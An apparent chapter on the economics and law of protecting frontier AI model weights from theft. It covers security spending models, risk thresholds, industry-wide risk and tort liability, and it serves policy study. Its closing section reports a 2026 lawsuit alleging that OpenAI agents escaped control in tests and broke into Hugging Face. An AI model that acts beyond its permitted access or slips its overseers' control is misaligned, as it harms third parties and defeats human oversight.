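If avL is 1 or less, the company should spend nothing extra. Gordon and Loeb separate the chance of an attack from the chance that it succeeds. Someone is practically always attacking a frontier AI company, so v combines the two here.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves, the best amount to spend on security never exceeds 37% of the loss the company would expect without extra security. For the formula above, the maximum is 25%.

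In their second family of curves, highly vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a company does best to spend nothing on protecting it. In one example, with $400,000 at stake, the company should spend nothing if an attack has less than about a 10% chance of success or more than about a 70% chance. An owner who thinks affordable security would hardly slow down a foreign intelligence service could reach the same conclusion about its weights. That would be a sensible way to save money on the property view, but on the hazard view it would be a reason to ask whether the company should keep the weights at all.

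### When other people's losses count

All the inputs in this example are invented. As before, v is 20% a year and a is 0.02 per million dollars. A theft would cost the owner $5 billion and everyone together $500 billion. The $500 billion is an average over the possible outcomes of a theft. For example, a 5% chance of a $10 trillion disaster averages out at $500 billion, even though most thefts would do far less harm.

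| | Owner counts only its own loss | Owner counts everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $5 billion | $500 billion |
| Best yearly spending | $174 million | $2.19 billion |
| Remaining chance of theft per year | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| Expected external harm per year | $22 billion | $2.2 billion |

The owner in the first column has a sound financial reason to stop spending at $174 million, because the last million saves it exactly a million dollars in expected losses. That last million also saves other people $99 million, which the owner ignores. Spending another $2 billion would prevent about $20 billion of expected harm a year, nearly all of it to others, but the owner has no financial reason to do so unless the law makes it pay for that harm.

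Even when we count everyone's losses, the best policy leaves a 0.45% yearly chance of theft. This remaining risk is inversely proportional to the square root of the loss, so a loss 100 times as large justifies one-tenth the risk. Someone who finds a 0.45% risk intolerable needs a reason other than a comparison of average costs and benefits.

### What the formula leaves out

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assume that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it is indifferent between a certain loss of $1 billion and a 1% chance of losing $100 billion. They accept that this assumption is unrealistic for an immense loss, and that a company that dislikes risk should spend more. The $2.19 billion is therefore better read as a minimum than a target.

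The formula also covers only one year, so it treats a theft as a one-year loss. A company can cut an excessive security budget the next year, but it can't get stolen weights back. Developers keep training new models, so the risk returns every year. At 4.5% a year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is 37%.

Because losses from a theft are permanent, the owner has reason to choose the larger security budget before anyone is sure how dangerous the weights are. Suppose the owner must choose between spending $174 million and $2.19 billion, and a theft would cause either $495 billion in external harm or none. The larger budget has the lower expected cost if the chance that the weights are dangerous is above about 9%.

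The hardest problem is that nobody knows v or a. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts from frontier developers does not show that the risk is low, even if no thefts went unnoticed. If five developers each held valuable weights for three years, and each faced a 4.5% yearly risk of theft, there would be an even chance that none of them suffered one. At a yearly risk of 18%, the chance would still be about one in twenty.

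The results change a great deal with the inputs:

| Assumption | Spending, own loss only | Chance of theft | Spending, everyone's loss | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $174 million | 4.5% | $2.19 billion | 0.45% |
| v is 2% instead of 20% | $21 million | 1.4% | $657 million | 0.14% |
| Spending is one-tenth as effective | $207 million | 14% | $6.57 billion | 1.4% |
| Spending is one-twentieth as effective | Nothing | 20% | $9 billion | 2% |

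The exact figures are therefore not very reliable, but in every row the owner spends far less than it would if it counted everyone's loss. The gap is widest when security is least effective, as it may be against the strongest states. In the last row, the owner gives up, although the public would want it to spend $9 billion.

The formula also assumes that a company can buy security in small amounts, each of which helps a little. In practice, an isolated data centre is useless until it is complete, so a company may have to choose between its present system and one that costs a billion dollars more, with little in between.

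### Several companies with equally dangerous weights

If several companies have dangerous models, a thief needs to steal from only one of them. If five companies each face a 4.5% yearly risk, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 20%. The next table shows how that chance falls as the companies cut their own risk to 0.45%, one after another.

| Companies that improve | Chance of at least one theft per year |
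|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One | 17% |
| Two | 14% |
| Three | 10% |
| Four | 6% |
| All five | 2% |

The first company to improve its security spends an extra $2 billion a year and lowers the total risk by about three percentage points. The public still faces a 17% chance of a theft somewhere.

The real situation could be worse, because thieves choose their targets. If an intelligence service would accept any frontier model and will keep trying until it gets one, better security at one company mostly diverts the service to a company with weaker security. The improvement greatly benefits the company that paid for it but does little to protect the public.

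Economists call this a weakest-link problem. A common example is a flood wall around an island, where each family builds the stretch along its own land. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so no family gains much by building higher than its neighbours. But if all the walls are high, a family that neglects its stretch puts everyone in danger, including itself. The families may therefore keep all the walls high or leave them all low, depending on what each expects the others to do. AI companies have a further reason to underinvest in security, since most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people.

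Thefts at different companies may also be connected, since a flaw in a chip or cloud service that all five companies use could expose all of them at once. If the risk at each company stays the same, thefts that tend to happen together make a year with no theft more likely. In the extreme case where all five companies lose their weights or none does, the chance of at least one theft is 4.5% instead of 20%. The 20% figure, which assumes the thefts are independent, is a reasonable middle case between shared flaws and thieves who move on to the next target.

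In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish called the problem a tragedy of the commons. Ladish runs the nonprofit Palisade Research and used to work on security at Anthropic. He guessed that protection from the strongest states would cost an AI company about a third of its budget, putting any company that paid for it at a disadvantage. Even if a government required the same level of protection from every company, he expected some to still have weak security.

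Ladish therefore saw a strong case for having fewer developers. If each company has a 4.5% chance of a theft each year, ten companies have a 37% chance of at least one, so having fewer developers does reduce the risk. But he also worried about a government monopoly over such a powerful technology. A common standard is a less drastic remedy. If it held each company's risk to 0.45%, ten companies would have about the same total risk as one company at 4.5%.

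### Anthropic's move to marginal risk

Anthropic gave a similar reason in February 2026 for turning its strictest security standards from promises into recommendations. Until then, it had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, pausing development if necessary. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now treats the risk from the whole industry as what matters. The company may justify going ahead partly by its marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what other developers' models unavoidably pose.

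The new policy puts conditions on this argument. Anthropic must still analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and must admit when that risk is significant even if its own contribution is small. If it considers the industry's risk high and relies partly on a marginal argument, it must compare its models and protections with its competitors'. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the board's members, as well as from the chief executive.

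People disagree about how much of a change this is. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the same day as the new policy, acknowledges a move away from "hard commitments" but points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Under the post on LessWrong, a commenter quotes an earlier description of such commitments, "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development", and finds it odd to read this as containing an unstated exception for when rivals don't delay. The warning did allow Anthropic to drop the commitments, but a reader could easily have thought the promise was firmer than it was.

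The best argument for the change is that the old promise, which was about absolute risk, could require a large sacrifice for a small gain. Suppose Anthropic is one of the five companies at 4.5% and can't lower its risk any further. The old promise would require it to delete its weights, even though this would only reduce the chance of a theft somewhere from 20% to about 17%. Its customers would move to the other four companies, and the public would lose whatever Anthropic's safety research and help to defenders were worth.

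The same numbers tell against the change when the question is how much to spend on security. If the first theft does all the damage, then

benefit of one company's improvement = cut in its own risk × chance that no other company is robbed × external harm

In this example, the improvement cuts one company's annual risk of theft by 4 percentage points, there is an 83% chance that none of the other four companies suffers a theft that year, and the external harm from a theft is $495 billion. The benefit is about $17 billion a year for an extra cost of $2 billion. The improvement would stop being worthwhile only if each of the other four had roughly a 45% chance of losing its weights every year. If thieves turned to other targets instead, the benefit would shrink, perhaps by a lot, but it would have to fall by nearly nine-tenths before it no longer covered the extra cost.

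A second objection is that every company can make the marginal argument at once. Each of the five can truthfully say that the others already create a 17% risk and that its own weights add less than four percentage points. If all five go ahead on that basis, the public faces the full 20% and nobody takes responsibility for it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) similarly warned in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that if companies count the risk from models they expect competitors to build, each may behave recklessly partly because it assumes the others will.

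The comparison point can also drift, as it can when companies publish weights. European transport regulation sometimes requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one, which stops risk from growing. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that AI companies compare new models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own last model or competitors' models. They warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises undetected. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise argues that measuring risk by comparison can gradually normalise intolerable levels. For theft, Anthropic also can't inspect its rivals' security, so it has to guess at the risk that supposedly makes its own contribution small.

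The change is defensible as a rule about when to pause, but it gives Anthropic too much freedom to tolerate weak protection. Anthropic's most useful remaining duty is to report absolute risk. If all five companies did that, a regulator could combine the figures into an estimate for the whole industry. It would learn almost nothing if each company said only that its own contribution was small.

### Making security cheaper for everyone

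If one company can do only so much alone, it may be better to lower the cost of security for all companies, as Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. He uses "security doomer" half-jokingly for someone who thinks that AI systems can't be protected from sophisticated states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worthwhile.

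Brundage acknowledges that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none would accept a measure that halved the speed of its research. A company might also never face consequences for poor security, because the public may not find out about a theft. Companies left to themselves will do only as much as they think competition allows, which he expects to be too little to stop the strongest states.

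But Brundage thinks, for much the same reasons as RAND, that people can make model weights much harder to steal. He compares weights to the private keys of the organisations that vouch for secure websites. Those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, and billions of people depend on them, yet their owners routinely keep them safe. The comparison is encouraging, but it understates the difficulty of protecting weights, because a key is small and does one simple job, while a frontier model has to run on many linked chips. Brundage also aims only to make theft cost much more than training an equally good model, not to make it impossible.

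The economic part of his argument is that a single company doesn't capture all the benefits of security research, so it invests too little in it. Governments can pay for the research and let every developer use the results. He also notes that countries with good controls on nuclear weapons help others to secure theirs, because almost nobody gains from a stolen bomb. He names two priorities:

- Governments could speed up confidential computing by funding research and testing, giving chip companies tax credits, and promising to favour the feature in future contracts.
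- Free, well-documented software could show companies how to let employees query and fine-tune a model without being able to copy it. Companies would then have worked examples to adapt instead of starting from scratch.

Gekker and colleagues add another reason to develop hardware made specifically for guarding weights. Such a device could be simpler than an ordinary graphics processor, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it works as designed.

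Research of this kind raises *a* in the Gordon-Loeb formula. In the next table, each of the five companies still counts only its own $5 billion loss, and only the amount of protection a dollar buys changes.

| Protection per dollar | Spending per company | Theft risk per company | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | $174 million | 4.5% | 20% |
| Twice as much | $133 million | 3.2% | 15% |
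| Four times as much | $99 million | 2.2% | 11% |
| Ten times as much | $66 million | 1.4% | 7% |

Doubling the protection per dollar lowers the total risk more than having one company spend an extra $2 billion a year. It also doesn't require any company to act against its own interests, which is the main attraction of Brundage's proposal. But the companies take part of the gain as savings by cutting their security budgets. Even a tenfold improvement leaves a 7% chance of theft, so a strict standard is still needed, though shared research makes it easier to afford.

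### Three ways to set a limit

Cost-benefit analysis compares the price of each precaution with the harm it prevents. Counting everyone's losses gives the $2.19 billion budget. The method forces people to state their assumptions, but its results depend mostly on those assumptions. Ziosi and colleagues consider it poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to price. According to Koessler and colleagues, few regulators seem to have used it systematically to set limits. The shipping industry is an exception, but it measured benefits by companies' revenue, which would miss much of what AI might contribute to science.

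A second approach, common in British safety regulation, requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. It deliberately favours safety by making the owner keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, the owner in the example should spend $7 billion to reduce the theft risk to 0.14%.

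ALARP usually applies to risks between two fixed limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

The third approach sets a fixed limit on the likelihood of catastrophe, which no benefit can justify exceeding. American aviation guidance, for instance, limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. Regulators often set stricter limits for larger accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely, although making it ten times less likely would be enough to keep the expected number of deaths the same.

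To see how far these rules differ, suppose that one theft in a hundred leads to an attack that kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite British limits for transporting dangerous substances and Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, both for accidents with 1,000 deaths. Applied to the company in the example, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Highest theft risk per year | Yearly spending needed |
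|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit, owner's loss only | 4.5% | $174 million |
| British "unacceptable" line (1 in 10,000) | 1% | $950 million |
| Cost-benefit, everyone's loss | 0.45% | $2.19 billion |
| ALARP with a factor of ten | 0.14% | $7 billion |
| British "acceptable" line (1 in a million) | 0.01% | $100 billion |
| Swiss "unacceptable" line (1 in a billion) | 0.00001% | $100 trillion |

The risk the owner chooses exceeds even the loosest public limit. Under the Swiss limit, a company could not keep the weights at all, because $100 trillion is close to a year's output of the world economy. Copying another industry's number is therefore not enough to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the accepted numbers differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

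A fixed ceiling still has a big advantage over the other two approaches because a regulator sets it in advance, which makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it has reached is fine. Cost-benefit analysis stops giving useful answers if someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss, because any finite amount of spending then looks too small. A ceiling on the probability of extinction at least gives a company a target.

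The ceiling should apply to the industry as a whole. American regulators once had a separate limit for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced them with a single limit roughly equal to their sum. Likewise, if the public will tolerate a 1% yearly chance of a theft from any company, each of five companies can be allowed only about 0.2%, and meeting that limit would cost each of them almost $5 billion a year. If the regulator instead allowed 1% per company, every new developer would raise the total risk.

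The most sensible rule for dangerous weights is probably an industry-wide ceiling on the risk of theft, combined with a duty to reduce the risk below that ceiling as far as is reasonably practicable (ALARP), so that a company that meets the ceiling can't ignore a cheap improvement. Regulators can't apply the ceiling mechanically, because nobody can measure a theft risk of 0.2%, and a company under pressure to meet the number could produce a lower estimate. Koessler and colleagues recommend using limits on risk mainly to decide which capabilities call for which safeguards. A regulator could estimate what security would keep the risk from a model with certain biological skills below the ceiling, then require that security and inspect it. If no available security is good enough, the company can remove the danger, for example by deleting the weights. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls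 eliminating hazards the first line of defence, followed by reducing the risk from those that remain.

### Who may accept the risk

On the property view, the owner alone decides how much risk of theft to accept. A company can accept a 4.5% chance of losing $5 billion, just as a homeowner can decline insurance. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard measure for such decisions called risk-bearing capacity, which is how much risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. An AI company might stay well within that capacity while its weights put millions of outsiders at risk.

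On the hazard view, the owner has no standing to accept the $22 billion of expected harm that falls on others each year. Including that harm in its calculations doesn't change this, because the people at risk haven't agreed to it and most of them won't share in the profits. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust also lack that standing because neither represents the public, though their approval is a useful check on the chief executive.

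Koessler and colleagues argue that when an activity can harm outsiders, regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set these limits. How much the company can decide depends on the rule. Under cost-benefit analysis, a public body should choose the values, such as how much to count for each death, and the company can use them to work out its budget. Under ALARP, the company may argue that a further precaution costs too much, but the regulator judges whether the cost is grossly disproportionate. Under a fixed ceiling, the company can choose only how to stay below it.

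A national regulator, like the owner, can undercount the harm from theft, because stolen weights could harm people anywhere and a government may care mainly about its own citizens. A regulator that counts only a tenth of the $500 billion loss will be satisfied when the company spends $657 million and leaves a 1.4% chance of theft, three times the risk it would accept if it counted everyone's losses.

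## Who pays when stolen weights cause harm

A theft may still happen however strict the limit on risk, and somebody then has to pay for the harm. Suppose a frontier developer in San Francisco postpones a security upgrade to save money. A foreign ransomware gang gets in through the weakness the upgrade would have fixed, copies the weights and fine-tunes away the model's refusals. Four months later, the gang uses the model to shut down 20 hospitals for a week, and several patients die. The gang is out of the courts' reach, so the families and the hospitals sue the developer.

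On the property view, people who sue the developer over harm caused by stolen weights are suing a fellow victim, which has its own claims against the thieves. On the hazard view, the developer should be liable for that harm because it was responsible for something dangerous and failed to contain it.

Courts have had no such case to decide. The closest precedents, which concern stolen cars, guns and explosives, come from tort law, the mostly judge-made rules on when one person must compensate another for harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects these rules to govern most of the physical danger from frontier AI until regulation gets stronger. As RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* points out, the rules differ considerably from state to state, so the families might win in one state and lose in another.

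### Did the developer owe the patients a duty?

The families' most obvious claim is negligence. They must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused their loss.

An owner's duty to guard against misuse by a thief depends heavily on what is taken, as two California cases show. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a woman left her car in a San Francisco street with the key in the ignition, and a thief drove it into a motorcyclist. The state's supreme court held that she had no duty to protect other road users from a thief's bad driving. A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham*, some young men who had been drinking started an unlocked bulldozer, couldn't stop it and abandoned it, and it rolled on through a house. The court found a duty in that case because a bulldozer attracts meddlers and does enormous damage when the wrong person runs it.

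Frontier weights are more like the bulldozer, and their owner knows that capable people want them. Similar knowledge mattered in *Jupin v. Kask* (2006), where a man with a history of violence took a gun from a house he could enter freely and shot a police officer. The highest court in Massachusetts held that the homeowner had a duty to ensure the guns in her house were properly secured.

The developer would reply that its potential victims include everyone who depends on a computer. In *Valentine v. On Target* (1999), Maryland's highest court accepted a similar argument from a gun shop. It held that the shop owed no duty to a woman killed with a gun stolen from it, partly because such a duty would extend to the whole public. But a large class of potential victims does not always rule out a duty. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a federal judge in New York ruled that the airlines and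 their security contractors owed a duty to people on the ground, whom they could not have identified in advance.

A California court would probably recognise a duty to the patients. The hospitals may find it harder to recover their lost revenue. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover purely financial losses in negligence. If the gang had attacked banks instead of hospitals, most of the victims might have had no negligence claim. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts compensate some financial losses when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer, but this is not yet law.

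### Was the developer careless?

American courts often judge care by a test from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if it skips a precaution and

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm. In practice, P × L means the expected harm that the precaution would prevent.

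In the earlier example, a $50 million upgrade would save the developer $20 million and other people $500 million. If the developer sues the gang for stealing a trade secret, only the $20 million counts, so the developer can skip the upgrade and still seem to have taken reasonable care of its property. If the families sue the developer, the court counts the full $520 million, so the same decision can be negligent towards the public.

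A jury won't have such exact figures. It will look at what other AI companies do, what the developer promised and what its own engineers recommended. A developer that skips the industry's common precautions without substituting anything equally rigorous is more likely to lose. Following industry custom isn't a complete defence, though. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios then, but Hand still found the owner negligent because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

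### Did the carelessness cause the deaths?

The families must show that the deaths probably would not have happened if the developer had been careful. That requires proof about both the theft and the attack.

For the theft, the families must show that the upgrade would probably have kept the gang out. If it would have cut the yearly risk of theft from 4.5% to 0.45%, it would have prevented nine thefts in ten, so it probably would have prevented this one. If it would have cut the risk only to 3%, it would have prevented one theft in three, and the families would lose without other evidence, even though the upgrade was well worth its price. They could still win with direct evidence, such as logs of the gang using the weakness that the upgrade would have fixed. If the thief had been a foreign intelligence service, the developer could argue that no affordable upgrade would have stopped it.

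The developer would argue that the gang could have carried out an equally damaging attack with a free open-weight model. This is the marginal-risk test again, and it gets easier for the developer to meet as the stolen model ages. An attack in the first month would seem to depend on the stolen weights, but after a year a jury might well decide that the gang didn't need them.

### Does the thief's crime let the developer off?

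Even if the carelessness led to the deaths, the developer can argue that the gang's crimes broke the legal link between them. Lawyers call such an event a superseding cause. Courts have disagreed about it for decades:

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), Washington, D.C. | A driver left a truck unlocked with the key in it, and a thief ran someone over within two hours | Owner liable |
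| *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone* (1981), Indiana | A man stole dynamite in Kentucky and blew up a house in Indiana weeks later | Owner not liable |
| *Steinle v. United States* (2021), California law | Someone stole a ranger's loaded pistol from a parked car, and four days later a man fired it on a San Francisco pier and killed a woman | Ranger's employer not liable |

*Ross* is better reasoned. The driver had broken a local rule against leaving unlocked vehicles unattended, and the court recognized that the rule existed largely because of thieves. If a precaution is necessary because of crime, it makes little sense for a crime to excuse the person who skipped it. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, takes the same position when a crime is one of the hazards that made the conduct negligent. A developer that publishes a plan to stop criminal gangs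 can hardly claim that a theft by one was unforeseeable.

But *Bridges* and *Steinle* are factually closer to the hospital case, because time passed and the harm happened elsewhere. The developer's lawyers would stress the four months and the distance. The families would answer that a pistol can pass through many hands by chance, whereas a gang that steals a hacking model presumably means to hack with it. That answer would be weaker if the suit were about a buyer who got the weights from the gang and used them to make a virus.

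A jury can also divide the blame. In the litigation over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, a New York jury assigned 68% of the fault to the Port Authority, which owned the building and had ignored warnings about its underground car park, and 32% to the terrorists. The state's highest court later dismissed the claims because the Port Authority had governmental immunity, a defence that a private AI company doesn't have. The families in the hospital case could probably reach a jury, but they would be far from certain to win.

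### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the families would not have to prove carelessness. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies to take safety seriously*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay for any harm the animal does, however good the cage was. American courts apply a similar rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting, and *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Tech Policy Press) argues for extending it to advanced AI.

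The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats an activity as abnormally dangerous, and so subject to strict liability, if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Storing frontier weights is uncommon, since only a few companies do it. The risk also persists despite good security, because no developer can reliably keep out the strongest states. But "everyone involved" arguably includes the thief. Unlike dynamite, which can explode even when handled carefully, weights on a server cause no harm until someone misuses them.

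Courts have split over stored explosives too. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide what they had taken, damaging buildings up to two miles away. The Alaska Supreme Court held the storage companies strictly liable and ruled that the crime did not break the chain of causation. But the Indiana court in *Bridges* refused to apply strict liability to dynamite that a thief had carried off. English law is less favourable to victims. In *Rickards v. Lothian* (1913), the Privy Council held that an occupier was not strictly liable for a flood that a stranger had deliberately caused by blocking a washbasin.

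Under current law, the families would probably lose a strict liability claim. Two law professors disagree about whether legislators should change that. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that AI companies create risks for other people. He thinks that if victims have to prove negligence, companies pay for too little of that risk. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it takes better account of benefits that a developer provides to society but can't charge for. If a company had to pay for all the harm its model caused but could charge for only some of the benefits, it might hold back a model that was useful overall.

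Ramakrishnan's objection is strong against liability for customers' misuse of a model, because the public gains a lot from broad access. It is much weaker against liability for theft, because the public gains nothing when a gang obtains the weights, and a developer can reduce its exposure without withdrawing the model, for example by keeping fewer copies. Strict liability for stolen weights is therefore easier to justify than strict liability for everything a model does.

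Product liability, the strict liability rule for defective goods, is a poor substitute. Ramakrishnan lists storing weights among the activities it does not cover, and the developer did not sell anything to the gang.

### When the victims can't trace the model

All these claims assume that the families know whose model the gang used. The hospitals see locked computers and a ransom note, which may not reveal whether an AI model was involved. If the gang had used the developer's service, the developer would have records of the account and the requests, but only the gang has records of how it used a stolen copy.

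In his article, which LawAI republished, Weil expects AI harms to be easier to trace to a particular company than climate damage, though not perfectly traceable. He is probably right about harms to a chatbot's customers, but probably too hopeful about harms from stolen weights. The families might not be able to identify the company until the police seized one of the gang's servers.

Courts have a partial remedy when the victim can narrow the possible culprits to a few. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not tell whose pellet had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the pellet wasn't his. A court could treat two developers the same way if they had carelessly lost their weights to the same gang, but not if nobody knew about the thefts.

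Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages AI companies from investigating and disclosing risks, and so he calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse." A company that keeps detailed access logs, for example, may be creating evidence for a lawsuit that ruins it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which counts theft among the dangers of developing AI, proposes documentation requirements that draw on nuclear energy and aviation. Courts could reinforce such requirements by presuming that a developer without proper logs was at fault.

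### When the harm exceeds the company's assets

A company can't pay more than it has. In the spending example from the previous section, a theft would cost everyone together $500 billion. If the owner can lose at most $100 billion before it goes bankrupt, and would lose all of it after any theft, the Gordon-Loeb formula gives

z* = (√(0.02 × 0.2 × 100,000) − 1) / 0.02 = 950

in millions of dollars. The owner spends $950 million a year and leaves a 1% risk of theft, more than twice the 0.45% that would be best for society. Another $1.2 billion of spending would prevent about $2.8 billion of expected harm each year, but that harm would fall on people whom a bankrupt company couldn't pay.

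Even so, this liability would achieve about nine-tenths of the possible saving relative to an owner that counts only its own $5 billion loss. But that estimate assumes a bankrupting judgment after every theft. The next table relaxes that assumption in two ways.

| What the owner faces | Average loss to the owner per theft | Yearly spending | Theft risk | Expected external harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
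| No liability | $5 billion | $174 million | 4.5% | $22 billion |
| Liability only for the one theft in 20 that ends in disaster | $9.75 billion | $262 million | 3.2% | $16 billion |
| A bankrupting judgment after one theft in ten | $14.5 billion | $331 million | 2.6% | $13 billion |
| A bankrupting judgment after every theft | $100 billion | $950 million | 1% | $5 billion |
| Liability for all harm, with unlimited assets | $500 billion | $2.19 billion | 0.45% | $2.2 billion |

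The second row is the most worrying because it may be the most realistic. If most thefts do little damage but one in 20 causes a $10 trillion disaster, nearly all the expected harm comes from the disasters. Bankruptcy spares the owner 99% of the damages in those cases, so liability barely changes the owner's behaviour.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the same problem, that most of the expected harm lies in disasters too large to compensate. He proposes that when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe the company risked. In Noema, he argues that developers should be liable for creating uninsurable risks because they can't be held liable for the catastrophes themselves.

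In the hospital case, the jury would therefore consider both the deaths and what else the gang might have done with the model. To cover the whole risk in the example, each of the 19 milder thefts would need an award of more than $500 billion. The owner could pay only $100 billion, but the threat of losing that much after every theft would raise its spending from $262 million to $950 million. Weil's proposal would correct most of the problem, as long as the milder thefts are discovered and harm somebody who can sue.

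It would also require a change in the law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's proposal, names two main gaps in current law, the need to prove negligence and the limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If the hospital victims won $50 million in compensation, that would normally keep the punitive award below $500 million.

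### Insurance, pools and public money

Legislators could instead require developers to buy liability insurance. In a talk published by the Berkman Klein Center, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil combines strict liability with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer that had to pay the full $500 billion would charge at least $5 billion a year to cover a 1% risk of theft, and about $2.2 billion to cover a 0.45% risk. The developer would save money by buying the extra security, even though it could not pay the damages itself.

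Insurance works only if the insurer can measure the security and pay the claim. Nobody can measure the risk of theft precisely enough, and no private insurer could pay a $500 billion claim. Insurers also avoid covering state-backed thieves, who matter most. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks.

The nuclear industry deals with the shortage of insurance by pooling liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial reason to care about one another's safety. A similar pool could ease the weakest-link problem among AI companies, since each could lose money if a careless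 rival's weights were stolen. If five developers each pledged $100 billion, victims could receive $500 billion, though few companies could raise $100 billion in a crisis.

Above some level of harm, only a government can pay. Days after September 11, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and set up a public fund, which paid victims and their families about $7 billion. Japanese law made Tepco, which operated the Fukushima plant, liable without limit for the 2011 accident, but had required it to hold only 120 billion yen of cover. The government had to advance the trillions of yen that Tepco paid out. In both cases, public money compensated people far faster than lawsuits would have. But a developer that expects a rescue has less reason to prevent a disaster, so the government should charge developers in advance for its guarantee, and charge careless ones more.

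Nuclear law also specifies whom victims should sue. The Vienna Convention of 1963 assigns liability to the operator of the nuclear installation and normally exempts its suppliers. The operator must pay, up to a limit, even if it was not careless. If stolen nuclear material causes damage, victims can bring claims against the operator for up to 20 years after the theft.

If this rule applied to weights, the developer would be liable for the hospital attack, even if the gang had broken in through a cloud provider. The families would not need to prove carelessness or argue about the thief's crime. The developer could demand better security from the cloud provider by contract, but a provider that is exempt from lawsuits may take less care.

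| Arrangement | What it does for victims | What it does to the developer's care | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory insurance | Guarantees money up to the insured amount | Improves it if premiums reflect security | Insurers can't measure or cover the largest risks |
| Industry pool | Provides more money than one company has | Gives rivals a reason to press for it | A crisis could weaken every member at once |
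| State backstop | Pays when private money runs out | Weakens it unless the state charges for the risk | Taxpayers bear the loss |
| Channelling to the developer | Gives them one defendant and no need to prove fault | Concentrates the incentive on the developer | Victims must still identify the model |

These arrangements work best together. Channelling determines who is liable, insurance and a pool ensure there is money to pay, and the state covers the rest. But they do little for families who can't find out whose weights the gang had.

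### California's suit against OpenAI

In the nearest real case, which involves no stolen weights, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 to the public.

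*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The families in the hospital case would need to show that theft was foreseeable too. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Under *The T.J. Hooper*, this would probably be a weak answer to a negligence claim.

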